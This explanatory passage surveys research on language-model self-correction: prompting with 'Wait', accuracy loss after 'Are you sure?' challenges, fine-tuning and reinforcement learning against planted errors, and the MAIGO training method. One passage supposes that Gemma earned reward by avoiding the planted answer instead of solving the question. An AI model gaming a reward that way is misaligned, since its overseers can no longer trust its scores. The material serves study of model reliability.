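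### Adding "Wait"

Tsui noticed that when a reply contained an error, several reasoning models most often continued with a word such as "Wait". He then added "Wait" after errors planted in the replies of models that don't reason before answering, so that a model might have to continue from "The answer is 3. Wait". This cut the self-correction blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows average accuracy over the three sets of errors for four models, each next to a reasoning model from the same family.

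| Model | Error in its reply | Error followed by "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Adding "Wait" after an answer doesn't change the model's weights or hint at where the error is or what the right answer would be. The models must therefore have already been able to correct these errors, but they didn't start doing so on their own. "Wait" gets them to start because it would be odd to end the reply there.

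This shows latent ability only for errors that a model has the knowledge to correct. Many natural errors are probably not of that kind, and adding "Wait" can't supply missing knowledge. The word also hints that something is wrong. In Tsui's tests the hint was always true because every reply contained an error, but someone who added the word to every reply would also be adding it to correct answers.

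### When a second look does harm

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to right answers when models are asked to reconsider. They asked seven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All seven became less accurate. The last column of the table isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other three.

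| Model | Right at first | Right after the challenge | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% |

Llama changed most of its answers whether they were right or wrong, so the challenge did little to help it pick out the wrong ones. GPT-4o was over twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but it still lost accuracy because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

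Gemma always kept its earlier answer when it could see that answer and received no advice, but a question like "Are you sure?" seems to act as advice. Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly each layer of Llama 3 8B favoured the right answer, and found nearly the same pattern after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong."

Results were similar on harder tasks. GPT-4o's score on programming problems fell from 79.4% to 72.6%, and its success rate in a simulated household fell from 35.1% to 14.2%. In one household task, a model first succeeded in putting two pillows on a sofa by carrying them one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to save effort by picking up both at once, which the simulation didn't allow.

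Whether reconsidering helps depends heavily on how many answers were right to begin with. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, express this as:

**accuracy afterwards = (share right at first × share of right answers kept) + (share wrong at first × share of wrong answers fixed)**

Suppose a model keeps 90% of its right answers when challenged and fixes 40% of its wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 100 answers.

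| Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| 80 | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 81 | 4 | 85 |

The same behaviour gains 15 answers in the first row and loses 5 in the last. The break-even point is the share of wrong answers fixed, divided by that share plus the share of right answers overturned:

**0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80**

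For GPT-4o's rates in the yes-or-no test, the break-even point would be about 72%, and the model started at 84.1%. Yang and colleagues found the same contrast between models when they simply asked school maths questions a second time. Llama 3 8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, even though GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers. The two shares also change with the questions, because a strong model's few mistakes tend to be on hard questions.

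According to the formula, rechecking is more useful when somebody has a reason to doubt the answer. If the farmer asks for a recheck only when a figure looks too high, a larger share of the rechecked answers will have been wrong at first than if a program challenges every reply.

### Wording the challenge

Prompting a model to be more critical or more confident usually improves either the share of right answers it keeps or the share of wrong answers it fixes, at the expense of the other. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B each question again without comment, it kept 90.9% of its right answers and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones, averaged over three sets of questions. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised the share fixed to 48.7% but lowered the share kept to 67.8%. A prompt that encouraged confidence raised the share kept to 96.2% but lowered the share fixed to 14.6%.

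Still, some wordings are better than others. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that reconsidering works if the prompt is fair and the model runs at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. Zhang and colleagues used temperature zero and a prompt they considered fair, and accuracy fell anyway. But they asked the model whether it was sure, which isn't very fair if "Are you sure?" affects a model much like "You are wrong". On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 1.8 points when Yang and colleagues only repeated the question, and lost 12.1 points when Zhang and colleagues asked whether it was sure. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

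Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the original question after the challenge. They had found that when a model overturned a right answer, the challenge often influenced the new answer more than the question did. With the question repeated, GPT-4o overturned 6.0% of its right answers instead of 11.3%, and almost all of the loss in accuracy disappeared. Llama 3.1 8B improved only slightly and still overturned 52.8%. This repair adds only one sentence to the prompt. The researchers tested it on both right and wrong answers, but only with short yes-or-no questions.

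### Fine-tuning on second answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples. Zhang and colleagues took conversations in which a model had abandoned a correct answer and edited the model's second reply so that it kept the answer. They fine-tuned the GPT models on just ten of these conversations and Llama on four. All three models then stopped overturning correct answers on the yes-or-no questions.

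The models didn't all learn the same thing, though. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 4.1 points after the challenge, so it still fixed about a quarter of its wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B's rose by only 0.7 points, so it fixed about 2% of its wrong answers, compared with 68% before. Llama seems to have learned to repeat its answers, right or wrong, which is still better than changing most of them regardless.

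GPT-4o's training carried over to some new tasks. Before training, reconsidering its programs lowered its score by 6.8 points; afterward, it raised the score by 3.2. In the simulated household, reconsidering still lowered its score by 20.2 points.

Yang and colleagues trained a model to give the right final answer to questions shown with either a right or a wrong first answer. With this mix, the model couldn't succeed by always keeping the first answer or always changing it. The training increased both the share of right answers the model kept and the share of wrong answers it corrected, which none of their prompts could reliably do.

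### Fine-tuning on corrections

Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which typically include false starts and corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average.

| Questions | User's label, before | User's label, after | Model's label, before | Model's label, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% | 82.9% | 8.8% |
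| School word problems | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% | 97.1% | 34.7% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 88.9% | 21.2% |

The model became far better at correcting errors in its own reply, but on the first two sets it became worse at correcting the user's errors. That decline also makes the blind spot look smaller, because the blind spot is measured as a ratio. If accuracy on errors labeled as the user's had stayed at 65.2% on the school problems, the remaining blind spot would have been about 44% instead of 34.7%.

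The model improved on mathematical errors even though over 98% of the traces came from other subjects, which is good evidence that it learned a general habit of correcting and not just more mathematics. More data didn't always help more, since DeepSeek's own version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 600,000 traces, still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. All the replies in these tests were short and contained an error, so the tests don't show whether the trained model would "correct" right answers or find a mistake many pages back.

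Feng and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach models to correct users' errors. They first tested where in a model's working a correction helps most, by inserting true corrections, false corrections or none at different points. True corrections near the start helped most. In the canal problem, this would mean correcting the equation before calculating anything with it.

The researchers then wrote 1,054 training examples that begin with such a correction. Training on them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on problems with a wrong equation from 85.6% to 95.7%, compared with 88.2% when it was only told to correct errors. The paper describes the trained model's accuracy as only 0.03% below its accuracy without a wrong equation, but the main table gives the latter as 98.0%, which would make the gap 2.4 points. The trained model tried to correct every wrong equation, and 80.4% of its corrections were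 accurate.

The training and test problems were different, but all were short maths problems. Each test problem came with either a wrong equation or none, so a model could have disputed every equation without lowering its score. A problem in which a farmer supplies the correct formula would be a useful further test.

### Training a model to start again

Fine-tuning can also target contextual drag. A model can reject a failed draft and still do badly, so Cheng and colleagues trained models to start over after judging a draft incorrect, reasoning about the problem as though they had never seen the draft.

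This improved accuracy, but not to the level models reached without a draft, possibly because the failed draft stays in the context after the restart and can still influence the new attempt. The method also depends on the model judging the draft correctly, since accepting a wrong draft prevents the restart and rejecting a correct one discards useful work.

### Rewarding the right answer despite a planted error

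In the fine-tuning methods so far, somebody has to supply good replies for the model to learn from. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the replies that the model writes itself. Nam and colleagues used it to make models resist errors in the context. With the farmer's formula as an invented example, the training works as follows:

1. **Choose a question with a known answer.** The question asks which fraction of base area times height gives a cone's volume, and offers one half, one third, one quarter and two thirds.
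2. **Plant an error.** The context includes a wrong option, either as the user's suggestion ("I think the answer is one half") or as the model's own earlier reply.
3. **Let the model answer.** It can write whatever it likes before it chooses an option.
4. **Score only the final answer.** "One third" earns the reward and anything else earns nothing. The model gets no credit for objecting to the error or for explaining it.
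5. **Adjust the model.** The training makes replies like the successful ones slightly more probable, then repeats the process with other questions.

A model may improve just from practising on the questions, so Nam and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way, with the same rewards but no planted errors. They trained each model on one set of questions per subject and tested it on that set and two new sets. The table shows average accuracy when the context contains an error.

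| Model and subject | Model's errors, ordinary training | Model's errors, planted-error training | User's error, ordinary training | User's error, planted-error training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, science and general knowledge | 39.5% | 42.8% | 12.7% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, science and general knowledge | 28.8% | 46.4% | 29.9% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, science and general knowledge | 58.6% | 58.4% | 62.7% | 61.8% |
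| Qwen2.5-3B, social reasoning | 46.3% | 62.7% | 27.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, social reasoning | 24.8% | 62.8% | 22.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, social reasoning | 47.3% | 65.2% | 40.4% | 61.0% |

The paper reports relative gains over ordinary training of 43% for the model's own supposed errors and 60% for the user's. The averages in the table give 38% for the model's errors, a rise of 15.5 percentage points, and the same 60% for the user's, a rise of 19.6 points.

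Some of the gain arises because ordinary training did poorly. On ARC's school science questions, when the prompt included a user's error, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% before any training, 14.4% after ordinary training, and 91.5% after planted-error training. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on the three science and general knowledge sets, though it already resisted errors fairly well on two of them.

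The models also improved on some question sets they hadn't trained on, but unevenly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 7.1. On GPQA Diamond's graduate-level questions, Gemma's accuracy after three planted replies rose from 4.0% to 33.8%.

Gemma may have reached that last figure by learning to avoid the planted answer. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out a wrong planted answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. Before training, Gemma scored only 13.6% on these questions even with no error in the context, so training probably didn't make it good at graduate-level science. If the planted answer is always wrong in training, avoiding it is an easy way to earn more reward.

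These gains all come from tests in which the suggested answer was wrong. Testing the trained models with correct suggestions as well would show whether they had learned to judge suggestions or only to reject them. The tests also used short contexts, with at most three earlier replies.

The training didn't reliably help models correct themselves over several real attempts. Nam and colleagues explain that the training protects an ability the model already has from a misleading context, but doesn't enable the model to solve a problem it has just failed.

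### Answering as though the earlier replies were hidden

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to behave in an ordinary conversation as it would if it couldn't see its own earlier replies. It uses tasks that a simulated user reveals piece by piece, as in the study by Laban and colleagues. The earlier replies stay in the context, and the method needs neither rewards nor example answers written by people.

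The training uses two copies of the model. The student holds a conversation and is given all of it, including its own earlier replies, while the reference is given only the user's messages. At each word of a reply the student has written, both copies assign a probability to every possible next word, and the training moves the student's probabilities towards the reference's. Because the replies come from the student's own conversations, it learns from the kinds of mistakes it makes.

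The reference isn't always a good guide, especially when the student's reply makes little sense without the hidden ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore give less weight to replies on which the two copies disagree strongly:

**weight = typical gap ÷ (typical gap + gap for this reply)**

The gap measures how differently the two copies rate the words of the reply. A reply whose gap equals the median so far in the conversation gets a weight of one half, and a reply with three times that gap gets one quarter.

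For the final answer, the reference also receives the full task statement, but not the solution. In about a fifth of the training steps, both copies receive the whole task in a single prompt, which keeps the student from getting worse at ordinary questions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Piece by piece, before | Piece by piece, after | Single prompt, before | Single prompt, after |
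|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 70.5% | 82.5% | 89.1% | 90.3% |
| Calls to software tools | 17.8% | 46.8% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Database queries | 42.2% | 50.0% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| Programming | 80.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% | 82.5% |
| Average | 52.8% | 66.1% | 79.3% | 78.6% |

The training closed about half of the gap between the two ways of giving the task. The best of three other training methods, a form of reinforcement learning, reached 57.6% in conversation. MAIGO improved results most on tool calls, where an early guess at a setting can stay in the context and end up in the final call. Llama 3.1 8B improved by a similar amount, from 50.7% to 66.1%.

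On these tasks, deleting the model's earlier replies may work about as well as the training. When Zheng and colleagues removed the untrained Qwen model's earlier replies before its last answer, average accuracy rose from 47.4% to 63.9%. That is a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 13.3 from MAIGO's training, though the comparison is rough because they scored the deletion test slightly differently.

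Training should keep the earlier replies available for when the user needs them. The experiment doesn't test this advantage, because the user supplies every requirement and the model never needs its earlier replies. A model that has learned to answer as though it hadn't written those replies might do worse when a user refers back to one. It might disregard its own correct work, just as a model trained on planted errors might disregard a correct suggestion.

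On single prompts, which contain nothing to ignore, the model scored about as well as before. The test problems were new, but they came from the same four kinds of task as the training problems, and each conversation covered only one short task. It is still unknown whether the habit would last in a chat with hundreds of messages, some of them building on earlier replies.
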